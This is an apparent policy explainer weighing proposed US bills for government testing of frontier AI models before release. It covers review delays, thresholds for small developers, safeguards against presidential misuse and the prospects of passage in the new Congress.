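White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have warned that overzealous testing could slow releases and hinder innovation, according to the Hindustan Times. The concern has some basis, since a 60-day review under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would last longer than the recent 49-day gap between a leading developer's frontier models. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

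The loss would be smaller if testing began before a model was finished, while the company was running its own checks. A common rule would delay every American developer, so none would lose its place to another. But Chinese developers would gain time. HotAir cites an index that put a model from the Chinese company Moonshot less than a point behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. American law could restrict the sale of such a model in the United States, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights. Amodei proposes slowing China with tighter controls on chips, which would help only if the controls worked better than they have so far. Chinese competition is a good reason to keep reviews short for models that show no sign of danger.

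### Would it hurt small developers?

Large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams, so new rules may protect them from smaller competitors that can't. HotAir quotes a complaint that the sample bill Anthropic circulated defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. But the framework behind that bill would cover only developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill keeps that condition, a small company could exceed the computing threshold without being covered.

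The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets different requirements for developers of different sizes. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish some information and report incidents. Only those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need annual independent audits. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, adds that a new Commerce under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is much less flexible, because Congress would have to pass a resolution to change its definition. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will exceed a fixed threshold.

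Exempting small developers has a risk, because a small company could adapt an open model for something dangerous. The government could deal with this by testing the most capable open models itself, at no cost to the small companies that use them.

### Could a president misuse it?

A president with the power to block models could punish a company that had criticized the administration, or quickly approve a friend's model. A testing laboratory might make such a decision look more scientific than it was. The events of 2026 make this a serious objection. Some officials thought Collin Burns lost his job as CAISI's director that April because of the White House's feud with Anthropic, where he had worked.

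The best reply is that the president can already do much of this without a law, as Anthropic's 19-day shutdown showed. A good law would limit that power by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would also have the government go through the courts. Judges would need a way to examine secret evidence, as they do in espionage cases. A company would find it hard to challenge a test it was not allowed to see, though company lawyers with security clearances could help.

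### Could the new Congress pass a law?

Sponsors will have to reintroduce these bills when the new Congress meets in January. If all 56 Democratic senators supported a testing bill, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Wiblin thinks this is probably possible because Republicans such as Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action on AI.

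President Trump opposes binding rules, though, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators and dozens of Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes at today's level of concern. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, although one exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice.

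Democrats disagree on how strictly to regulate AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a framework for frontier AI in October, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She is in line to lead the committee, which has had the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for more than a year. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want to ban superintelligence. Their bill would require federal permits for advanced AI development and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

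The easiest step would be to put more money for CAISI into a bill that the president cannot easily veto, such as the annual defense bill. Wiblin also expects support for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. Members of Congress could attach the rule that test results go to Congress unchanged, which would cost almost nothing. A power to block models looks much less likely for now. Wiblin thinks it might take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, and advises drafting good legislation before then, while there is time to think.
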